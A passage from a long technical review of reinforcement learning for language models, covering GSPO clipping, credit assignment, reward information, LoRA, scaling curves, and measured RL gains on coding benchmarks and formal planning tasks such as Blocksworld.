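and clipping now keeps or drops a whole rollout at once. The margins have to be much smaller, and Zheng and colleagues used 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above. If each token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 0.1 percent more likely, the answer as a whole becomes about 2.7 times as likely. GRPO would see 1,000 ratios of 1.001, all comfortably inside its range. GSPO would see a single ratio of 1.001, which is over its limit, and drop the answer if its advantage were positive.

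In the Qwen team's comparison, GSPO reached better scores with the same computing power even though it excluded about a hundred times as many tokens. It is less clear whether the new ratio caused the improvement. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports runs that clipped whole rollouts, as GSPO does, with and without weighting by the ratio. The learning curves mostly overlapped, though this was a preliminary test with one model on mathematics. Khatri and colleagues found that GSPO clearly beat a GRPO-style objective, but so did CISPO, a method that keeps a ratio for each token, caps the large ones and still learns from every token. Token ratios can evidently work, and part of GRPO's trouble may come from which tokens it excludes.

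### Credit within a long rollout

Both methods give every token in a rollout the same advantage. An agent may read the right file, form a wrong theory, drop it, find the bug, fix it and then forget one requirement. The whole rollout gets a single reward. If that reward is below the group's average, training makes the good steps less likely along with the mistake.

Partial credit helps rank rollouts but doesn't identify which step was at fault. In the earlier evaluation task, a model put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. If this had been a training task and the rollout had broken nothing else, the reward would have been 0.88. If the other attempts averaged 0.6, the rollout would get a positive advantage, and training would reinforce the misplaced functions along with everything else.

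Repetition makes the method work. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) describes how features of an answer that affect the reward vary with it, while irrelevant features do not, so the irrelevant features' effects on the model cancel out over many fresh samples. Rollouts that put the functions in the right place will score higher on average than those that don't. But this takes many samples, and longer rollouts presumably need more, since the blame is spread over more steps.

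GSPO makes the credit coarser in one respect, because all tokens also share the same ratio. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) and *HISPO* (2026) both object to this, the second because GSPO doesn't distinguish between intermediate segments of a reasoning trace. Zheng and colleagues had already offered a variant for multi-turn tasks in which each token can have its own advantage. The formula doesn't specify where those advantages would come from, so somebody would still have to grade the intermediate steps or use richer feedback, such as the error messages used by Hübotter and colleagues.

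### How little information one reward carries

In pretraining, a model learns from every token of text. In RL, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out, it may have to produce tens of thousands of tokens to get a single reward. He breaks the efficiency of learning into two factors, samples per unit of computing and bits per sample, and RL does badly on both.

The second factor is easy to calculate. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit, and less when the outcome is predictable. At q = 0.5, the rewards from a group of eight rollouts carry 8 bits in total. They carry about 3.8 bits at q = 0.1 and about 2.3 at q = 0.05. Partial credit raises the limit. A task with 12 checks has 13 possible scores, so each reward can carry up to 3.7 bits.

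The scores from a whole run contain very little information. The run by Mehta and colleagues had 108 steps of 128 rollouts, or 13,824 rewards. Even at a generous 7 bits each, these add up to less than 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, for a model with a trillion parameters. That is too little to hold the manual of a programming library the model had never seen, but easily enough to hold a habit such as going back over the request before finishing.

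This is why developers can often train a small add-on and leave the model itself alone. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each matrix of weights *W* and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA

*B* and *A* are thin matrices, γ is a constant, and training changes only *B* and *A*. The rank is their width. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

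Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested the idea on mathematics problems. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the pass/fail rewards could carry at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for that model had 3 million parameters. Training the adapter worked as well as training all the weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million rollouts, so by the same calculation its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits. Mehta and colleagues cite this argument and used a rank-32 adapter for their coding run.

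Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters by adjusting only 13 numbers, which control fixed random changes throughout the network. The model reached 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training by imitation with the same 13 numbers reached only 83 percent, perhaps because the model then also has to learn details of wording that don't affect the answer. The size of the gain on GSM8K is unclear, since the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76 percent in the text and 88.2 percent in a table. If the table is right, the model had little room to improve. The average over six tests, most of them much harder, is more informative. It rose from 40.3 to 53.2 percent with 196 trained numbers and to 55.2 percent with full training.

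A result like that is hard to explain unless the model already had most of the skill. Morris and colleagues also suggest that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed larger adapters for the same task. All these comparisons use math problems with short answers, so they don't show that tiny adapters are enough for long coding tasks.

### What more computing power buys

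Developers have been raising the computing power they spend on RL very quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite an increase of more than tenfold between two successive OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3. They spent over 400,000 hours of processor time (GPU-hours) to find out what such increases buy, and fitted their results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

*C* is the computing power used so far, and R(C) is the pass rate on problems held back from training. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the value of *C* at which the model has made half of the possible gain from R₀ to R_max, and *B* sets the curve's steepness. With *B* at 2, close to a value reported for the paper's best recipe, doubling the computing from C_mid takes the model from 50 to 80 percent of the possible gain. A second doubling takes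 it to 94 percent and a third to 98.

The curve, fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, closely predicted the second half. The recipe, called ScaleRL, had the highest ceiling in a comparison with other published recipes, a pass rate of 0.61. Some methods that looked better early on ended up lower.

The ceiling depends on the model, the recipe and the set of problems, and several changes raised it. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the RL computing. Other choices mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. One would expect some flattening anyway, because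 more computing in this study meant more passes over the same 53,000 or so problems.

A flattening curve shows that RL has reached its limit with this combination of model, recipe and problems, not that RL in general has. Further progress needs a better model, a better recipe or new problems, and the curve would look the same whether engineers or AI systems supplied them.

It's also unclear how often real runs get near their ceilings. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only late in training, far beyond what most groups can afford. Over the range they can reach, a simpler rule fits about equally well: each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. That rule can't hold forever, because a pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, but data from the middle of a run may not show where the levelling-off will begin. Both curves gave reliable forecasts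 for mathematics up to twice the compute already used, but more erratic ones for coding and planning, where training is noisier. Khatri and colleagues saw clean trends in a run that mixed mathematics with code, but left agents that work over many turns to future research.

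## Gains on coding and how much of them reinforcement learning explains

To measure what RL adds, a developer can score the same model before and after RL while keeping everything else the same, including the harness and the amount of reasoning allowed on each task. In most published runs, something else changed too, and sometimes that change had a larger effect than the RL.

### Contest problems

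DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known test of RL on its own. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes applying RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with pretraining only, without first training it to imitate good answers. The paper lists about 80,000 problems with checkable answers, some 17,000 of them in programming and the rest in mathematics, science and logic. Half of the reward depended on whether the answer was correct, and half on whether the model had put its reasoning and answer between the required markers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, pass@1 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

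It is less clear how well the base model could program, because the table that reports R1-Zero's programming score doesn't include the base model. R1-Zero reached a rating of 1444 on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, which put it ahead of about 80 percent of competitors.

The same table does show results for the company's main model, DeepSeek-R1, across four stages of training. The developers first trained the base model to imitate a few thousand worked solutions, then ran RL, then did a second round of imitation that included data on code engineering, and finally ran RL again. The last column below gives the points gained in the two RL stages as a share of the total gain over the last three stages.

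| Benchmark | First imitation stage | First RL stage | Second imitation stage | Second RL stage | Share of gain from RL stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 87% |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 | 88% |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 | 90% |
| Aider-Polyglot (%) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 59% |

RL accounts for nearly all of the gain on the first three benchmarks. It accounts for less on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, where the second imitation stage added 19 points. These shares are rough. The worked solutions for the first stage were cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero, so RL had already influenced the starting scores. But part of what RL then added only brought the model back to the level of R1-Zero, which scored 43.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 12.2 percent on Aider-Polyglot.

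*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares RL with a hand-built procedure for choosing among many attempts. OpenAI's o1, which learned through RL to reason at length before answering, had a Codeforces rating of 1673. GPT-4o, which did not have this training, was rated 808. To prepare for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI continued o1's RL on difficult programming problems. The resulting model, o1-ioi, was rated 1807.

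o1-ioi then wrote many programs for each problem. Discarding those that failed the example tests raised its rating to 2092. The full procedure, which also grouped programs that produced the same outputs and ranked the groups, raised it to 2214. The extra RL on coding therefore added 134 points, and the selection procedure added 407.

The later model o3 had much more RL and no such procedure, and it reached 2724. It had also learned to check its own work. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two outputs. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, and o3 later scored 396 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. Both could submit only 50 programs per problem. For o3, the developers simply chose the 50 attempts with the most reasoning out of 1,024.

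OpenAI credits RL for this improvement, and it may well be right. But the paper's main text doesn't give the number of training tasks or the amount of computing power used, and it doesn't establish that o1 and o3 shared the same pretraining. The version of o3 that attempted the olympiad problems also had newer training data. R1-Zero is better evidence for the effect of RL, although its before-and-after comparison is in mathematics rather than coding.

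### Repairing real software

Contest problems suit RL because they are short and a program can grade them quickly. Repairs to large projects take much longer to check, so DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering. The company acknowledges that R1 was not hugely better at this work than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat version of the same base model. On SWE-bench Verified, with the same harness, V3 scored 42.0 percent and R1 scored 49.2.

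Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided slow checks by never running the code. They started from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, and drew bug reports and repairs from a collection of 11 million pull requests. The model saw a report and the relevant files and wrote an edit. An edit in the wrong format received a reward of −1, and any other edit received a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its text matched the original developer's repair. Training took 1,600 steps of 512 rollouts each. A stricter reward that required an exact match stayed near zero throughout, because there are many ways to write the same repair.

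The researchers then gave each model the correct files from SWE-bench Verified and a single attempt at the repair.

| Model | Edits in the correct format | Problems repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After training by imitation | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

RL raised the model's success rate at repairing software by 29 points, to more than six times its original level, but imitation training that drew on the same pull requests came within about 5 points of that. Most of the original model's edits failed because of their format. Among correctly formatted edits, its success rate was 44 percent, compared with 36 percent after RL. The drop doesn't show that RL made the model worse, since the few edits it originally formatted correctly may have been for easier problems, but it suggests that much of the gain came from learning to format edits correctly.

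The paper's headline score of 41.0 percent comes from a different set-up, in which the trained model wrote 500 candidate repairs for each problem and the researchers used tests the model had also written to help choose one. With 20 candidates, the score was 33.6 percent.

Qwen3-Coder-Next has much higher scores, but it is harder to tell what RL contributed to them. The model solves about 71 percent of SWE-bench Verified while using only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. It was first trained on trillions of additional tokens of mostly natural text and code, then trained to imitate good answers. The team then trained four specialist models, two of them with RL, and taught a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* shows the effect of RL as curves that rise during the specialists' training, but it doesn't show how much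 RL added to the final model's score. As the software specialist improved during RL, its attempts also grew from about 50 to 130 turns per task.

### Further training of a strong coding agent

The Surge AI run on Kimi K2.7 Code comes closest to isolating the effect of RL on long coding tasks. Mehta and colleagues started with a model that was already good at such work and added only RL, using the 1,700 expert-written tasks and the gated partial-credit reward. They decided in advance to evaluate the final version of the model and did not tune settings on the benchmarks. On each benchmark, they used the same harness for the original and trained models.

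| Benchmark | Tasks | Harness | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | mini-swe-agent | 60.1 | 64.8 | +4.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | mini-swe-agent | 31.0 (public score) | 43.4 | +12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2 | 67.4 (public score) | 82.0 | +14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | mini-swe-agent | 1.4 | 12.1 | +10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0 | 7.6 | +7.6 |
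| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Claude Code | 5.0 | 25.0 | +20.0 |

DeepSWE tasks involve adding features to existing projects, and Terminal-Bench tasks involve hard command-line work. SWE-Marathon tasks involve building complete systems, which can take an agent many hours. Surge collected its training tasks before DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and the two newer versions of Terminal-Bench came out, so the training tasks could not have been copied from these benchmarks.

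During training the agent worked in a simple loop modelled on mini-swe-agent. The model also improved with two other harnesses, Terminus 2 and Claude Code, which have different tools and prompts. Such transfer isn't guaranteed, because an agent can learn habits that help only in the harness it trained with. However, only two benchmarks test this transfer, and one of them has just 20 tasks.

Some of the individual results could be luck. The 95 percent confidence intervals for SWE-Bench Pro (−0.2 to +9.7 points) and SWE-Marathon (−3.2 to +42.3) both include zero. Mehta and colleagues therefore pooled the results with a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the two models within each benchmark and then adds up the differences. They left out Terminal-Bench 3 because Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of it.

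Both models attempted the same number of tasks on each of the remaining five benchmarks. The original model solved 535 tasks and the trained model solved 606. If RL had made no difference, each model would be expected to solve half of the 1,141 total, or 570.5. The trained model solved 35.5 more than that. Given the size and difficulty of each benchmark, the standard deviation of the count is about 10.5, so the result is 3.4 standard deviations above the expected count. If RL had made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction would be about 0.0007. The corresponding probability for the three newer benchmarks alone is 0.004. The estimated gain across all five is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0.

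The test accounts for luck in a single evaluation of each model, but not for how much the result would vary if Surge repeated the training. Each in-house evaluation also ran only once. On SWE-Marathon, the largest gain in points is an increase from 1 to 5 solved tasks.

The two public baselines add another uncertainty, because scores depend on who runs the evaluation. In Surge's own run on DeepSWE, the original model scored 26.5 percent, 4.5 points below the public score, so using the public score made the gain look smaller. Surge has no run of the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a similar discrepancy in the other direction would reduce the gain from 14.6 to about 10 points. Without these two benchmarks, the pooled result is weaker but still significant (p = 0.02).

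Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks work. An independent replication would help, as would a comparison with imitation training, which achieved much of the gain in SWE-RL. The result is still good evidence that more RL can improve an already capable coding agent. According to the researchers, the model mostly got better at finishing work it had previously almost completed.

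### Better pretraining and answers from other models

A new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in much more than the amount of RL. Better pretraining alone can raise coding scores substantially. The Qwen team had an older model rewrite web pages without advertisements or formatting errors. Training on the rewritten pages raised the score on EvalPlus, a set of short programming exercises, from 54.4 to 63.1 percent. Wei and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 31.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified after extensive further training on raw pull requests. Their RL-trained model, almost nine times as large, scored 41.0 percent with the same harness.

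Pretraining also affects how much RL can achieve. DeepSeek's developers attribute R1-Zero's success partly to the large amount of mathematics and code in the base model's training data. The base model could already produce plausible solutions, and RL could make the good ones more likely. The same RL on a weaker base model would presumably have achieved less, so the final score can't be divided into fixed shares for pretraining and RL.

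Another possible cause is training on answers that other models wrote. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such answers in V3-Base's pretraining data, but found that some web pages in the data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. According to Wei and colleagues, every other open-source model in their comparison was trained on outputs from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Qwen team used a much larger Qwen model to generate its examples of agents at work.

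Gains are even harder to attribute when a model is trained on another model's answers, because the model that wrote the answers may have learned to write them through RL. DeepSeek deliberately used R1's solutions to train smaller models. A small model can therefore benefit from RL without being trained with it, and someone who considered only the small model's training would attribute the gains to imitation.

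### The software around the model

The harness can matter as much as any of these training methods. In results that Wei and colleagues collected from other groups, GPT-4o solved 23.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified with one harness and 38.8 percent with another. In the Qwen team's own tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 46.0 percent on SWE-Bench Pro with SWE-agent and 32.4 percent with mini-swe-agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 37.1 and 51.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, depending on the harness.

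These gaps are about as large as most of the gains in the Surge run, and they involve no training. If a company releases a new model together with a new harness and reports only the combined score, the improvement is weak evidence of how much RL contributed. The effects of the model and the harness can also be hard to separate in principle, since developers may train a model to work well with their own harness.

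### Gains that cost more at run time

RL for reasoning usually produces a model that writes much more before it answers. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), argues that most of the improvement comes from this extra writing. The computing a model uses to answer a question is called inference, and users or developers pay for it every time.

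Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. On hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 6 points higher than the older model with the same number of tokens. Using about 30 times as many tokens added another 28 points. By this measure, the extra tokens account for 82 percent of the total gain. The same calculation gives 63 percent on difficult science questions and 92 percent on practice problems for the AIME contest. Ord did not analyse any coding benchmarks.

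Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had used the same data and attributed about half of the gain to RL and half to inference. They counted all of the reasoning model's gain with its thinking mode off as an effect of RL. Ord points out that even in this mode it wrote about twice as much as the older model, so some of that gain came from inference.

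Ord's percentages are a better guide to where the computing costs arise than to what caused the progress. He accepts that RL taught the model to make good use of long reasoning. If the older model could not have used the extra tokens productively, the entire 34-point gain on the mathematics problems would disappear without RL. Without the extra tokens, 28 of those points would disappear. Both were necessary for the 28 points, so it makes little sense to credit only one. The 28 points therefore count in favour of RL on checkable tasks as an explanation of recent progress.

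Answer length and performance were closely linked in R1-Zero. After 8,200 training steps, its developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the length of its answers and its performance then jumped.

In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord asks how much further RL can go, using a chart that OpenAI published with o1. In that chart, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with a rise from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

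Such increases were affordable at first because RL was a tiny part of training costs. If RL costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, spending ten times as much on it raises the total by about 9 percent. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025. Ord expected there might be one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap increases in RL ran out.

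Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs will last. The price of reaching a given level of ability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, a small OpenAI reasoning model needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost was about a third as much. Ryan Greenblatt adds that even the high initial cost should be compared with the cost of having a person do the task.

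Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure poorly supported. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing axis of its o1 chart, and the slopes depend on few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the ScaleRL recipe improved more than twice as fast as a GRPO recipe on comparable benchmarks as computing increased, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

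The agent in the Surge run improved while taking fewer steps. The median number of steps fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. This doesn't prove that the trained model used fewer tokens, because a step can contain more or less reasoning, but longer attempts are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The Qwen specialist, which went from 50 to 130 turns, fits Ord's account much better.

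*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, discusses growth in RL and growth in inference as possible reasons why the length of tasks that models can complete has increased faster since 2024. It predicts that progress will slow by 2026 or 2027 in either case, because neither kind of spending can keep growing so quickly. A slowdown would therefore not show which of the two was responsible.

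### Which laboratories disclose enough

The published runs show that RL can raise coding scores by from a few points to more than ten, with larger gains on contest problems. They aren't enough to estimate how much of the progress in frontier models comes from RL. That would require comparing versions of a leading model trained with and without RL, using the same harness and token budgets, and outsiders don't have those versions.

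Meta's researchers disclosed enough about SWE-RL to work out how much RL contributed, including the starting model, the reward, the length of training and a comparison with imitation. Surge AI disclosed enough to estimate the effect of its run, but not to compare its tasks with cheaper ones. DeepSeek published results by stage, which allow a partial estimate of RL's contribution to R1. Alibaba's Qwen team describes its methods in detail but does not report how many points of the final model's scores came from RL.

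When Ord wrote his essays in October 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had not disclosed enough to show how much of the gains came from RL. He had to guess which model Sonnet 3.7 started from, and he could only estimate how RL spending compared with pretraining spending at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The xAI chart gave a rough ratio of the two for Grok 4, but it didn't show what the RL spending had achieved.

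The rise in Claude Code's success rate between September 2025 and May 2026 has the same problem. New models, more RL, longer reasoning and changes to Claude Code itself could all have contributed, and the tasks users gave it may have changed too. Anthropic could narrow down the causes by running its September 2025 and May 2026 models on the same tasks, with the same harness and token budget, and then repeating the test with the pre-RL versions of both models.

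## Gains on planning, from block puzzles to long tasks

"Planning" has two meanings in research on language models. In formal planning, the planner is given a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In the everyday sense, planning means keeping a long task on course, for example by doing things in a sensible order and noticing when an early decision has turned out badly. A program can check a formal plan exactly, so reinforcement learning should work well on formal planning. Everyday planning matters more for an agent that spends days on a software project, but it is hard to measure separately from the agent's other skills.

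### A puzzle with four blocks

The most common formal test of planning is Blocksworld, in which a hand that can hold one block at a time must rearrange stacks of blocks on a table. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives an example with four blocks. The blue block starts on the orange one, with the red and yellow blocks beside them. The goal is to have orange on blue, which can be reached in four actions.

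| Action | Must be true beforehand | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | Blue is on orange, blue is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds blue, orange is clear | Blue is on orange, blue is clear, hand is empty |
| Put blue down | Hand holds blue | Blue is on the table, blue is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds blue |
| Pick orange up | Orange is on the table, orange is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds orange | Orange is on the table, orange is clear, hand is empty |
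| Stack orange on blue | Hand holds orange, blue is clear | Orange is on blue, orange is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds orange, blue is clear |

The checking program keeps a list of everything that is currently true. Before each action, it checks the list for the facts that action requires, and if one is missing, the plan is invalid. Otherwise it updates the list and goes on to the next action. After the last action, it checks that the goal is on the list. A plan that skipped the second action would fail at the third, because the hand would still be holding the blue block.

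The checking program doesn't need a reference solution, so it accepts any legal plan that reaches the goal. It also needs only one pass through the plan, whereas finding a plan can mean searching through an enormous number of arrangements. Researchers usually write the rules in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and check plans with a program called VAL.

### The same puzzle in disguise

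*PlanBench* (2022) turned problems like this into a benchmark for language models, and its developers kept testing new models on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. By September 2024, the best model without special training in reasoning was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which solved 62.6 percent.

The researchers also disguised the problems by renaming the actions and conditions. "Pick up" became "attack", "put down" became "succumb", an empty hand became "harmony", and "block b is on block c" became "object b craves object c". The solution in the table becomes "feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, overcome c from b". The rules are otherwise the same, and a conventional planning program solves both versions equally easily. A language model that worked only from the stated rules would too, but one that relies on what it learned from text about blocks and hands can't use that knowledge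 in the disguised version. None of the ordinary models reached 5 percent on the disguised problems.

A lower score on disguised puzzles doesn't prove that a model was only remembering solutions, since people would probably also find "harmony" harder to keep track of than an empty hand. But unfamiliar vocabulary can't have been GPT-4's only difficulty, because it still scored only 10 percent when the researchers included a dictionary for translating the problem back into blocks.

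The first large improvement came with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. It solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. When the names were random strings of letters and digits, which it could not have seen before, it solved 37.3 percent. The follow-up *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar drop, from 94 to 52 percent, on a second type of planning problem.

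Longer problems were also much harder for o1-preview, which solved 23.6 percent of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 actions. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it impossible goals, it recognised 27 percent as impossible and wrote a full plan anyway for another 54 percent. Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds and cost 42 cents per problem.

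### Language models against planning programs

These earlier results are now mostly of historical interest. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with planning programs on 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools, while the planning programs had 30 minutes per problem. The programs were LAMA, the usual choice for such comparisons, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. A 2026 revision of the paper added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

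| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved in disguise (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu, and results varied widely by type of problem. Gemini solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, while LAMA solved 15, but it solved only 16 of the 45 about planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. Gemini's score fell only a little when the names were random, which is a more important result than its lead.

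The model's success on the disguised problems doesn't seem to depend on recognising them. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight types, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, but never the other four. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have lowered its results much more on the types it never recognised. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the types it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others.

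*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports an even wider gap, with GPT-5.2 solving all 48 problems in a hard Blocksworld set and Fast Downward solving 13 within five minutes. The researchers chose the problems to strain planning programs, so the result doesn't show how the two compare on typical ones.

Corrêa and colleagues think that training for reasoning probably explains the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. This fits the view that RL on checkable tasks is behind recent progress, but they compared finished products, which differ in many other ways. They also compared only the number of problems solved, not the computing resources used. The planning programs ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run.

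### Training models to plan

Some researchers have applied RL to planning directly. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten types of planning problem. The model first went through the training examples once, learning to imitate plans from a conventional planner. It then practised with GRPO, and VAL supplied the reward:

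- +1 for a valid plan that reaches the goal
- +0.1 for a well-formed plan that doesn't reach the goal
- −0.1 for a plan that breaks down because an action's requirements aren't met
- 0 for a syntax error or any other failure

Oddly, unreadable output scores higher on this scale than a readable plan with an illegal action. The scale still worked reasonably well, raising the share of valid plans on new problems of the ten familiar types from 51.9 to 78.1 percent. Two more rounds of imitation in the same format reached only 72.2 percent, although imitation with a more standard format reached 82.9 percent.

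*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why RL can beat imitation on planning tasks. Imitation can teach a model which steps tend to occur together in the examples, while RL makes it try other routes and learn which ones work.

Then Belcamino and colleagues tried two types of problem that had not been part of the training. Every version of the model scored zero on all 500 problems. The plans were mostly legal, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The small reward for legal but unsuccessful plans does not seem to be the cause, because the versions trained only by imitation wandered too. The study used one small model and ten types of problem, so it is weak evidence about frontier models, which evidently can handle unfamiliar types. But it does show that a model can score highly after RL on planning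 problems without having learned to plan in general.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can produce smaller gains when a model trains on many kinds of task at once. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 144 reasoning and planning tasks, each with more than 200 problems, and used 107 of them for training. Their Qwen models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, could write and run Python programs while answering. The models first learned to imitate 6,500 successful attempts by GPT-4o. They were then trained with ordinary GRPO, an RL method, which added only 3.4 points on average. In a separate comparison, RL on a single task raised the score by up to 27.4 points, but RL on all 107 tasks raised it by at most 3.3.

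Many problems in such a mixture are so easy or so hard that the model's attempts all succeed or all fail, which gives GRPO little to learn from. The training objective also penalized drift from the original model, and with little reward signal to oppose it, this penalty mostly pulls the model back to where it started.

The remedy was to train on the most informative problems first. The researchers had the model answer each problem 20 times, using four different strategies, and gave the problem a score of

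Π = 4*q*(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share of correct answers. A problem with 10 correct answers scores 1, and a problem with one correct answer scores 0.19. RL began with the highest-scoring quarter of the problems and added another quarter every 150 steps. This raised the average gain from RL to 9.3 points. The last quarter added little.

The largest model improved from 44.1 to 72.4 percent on the 37 tasks left out of training, but imitation probably contributed more to this gain than RL. The whole procedure added over 30 points on average across the three model sizes, but RL without the imitation stage achieved very little.

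It is also debatable whether these models learned to plan. In one Blocksworld example, the model wrote a program to search for a solution. The program ran out of time, so the model wrote one with a better search method, got an answer, and wrote a third program to check it. The model chose and wrote the search program, which then found the plan. This skill is useful, but it is at least as much a gain in programming as in planning. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) divides the work similarly. Its model translates an English description into PDDL, the planner Fast Downward looks for a plan, and the result serves as the reward. Finding a plan doesn't prove that the PDDL describes the same problem as the English, so a model can earn this kind of reward with a wrong translation.

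### The dispute over collapsing puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that RL had not given models a general ability to solve problems. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

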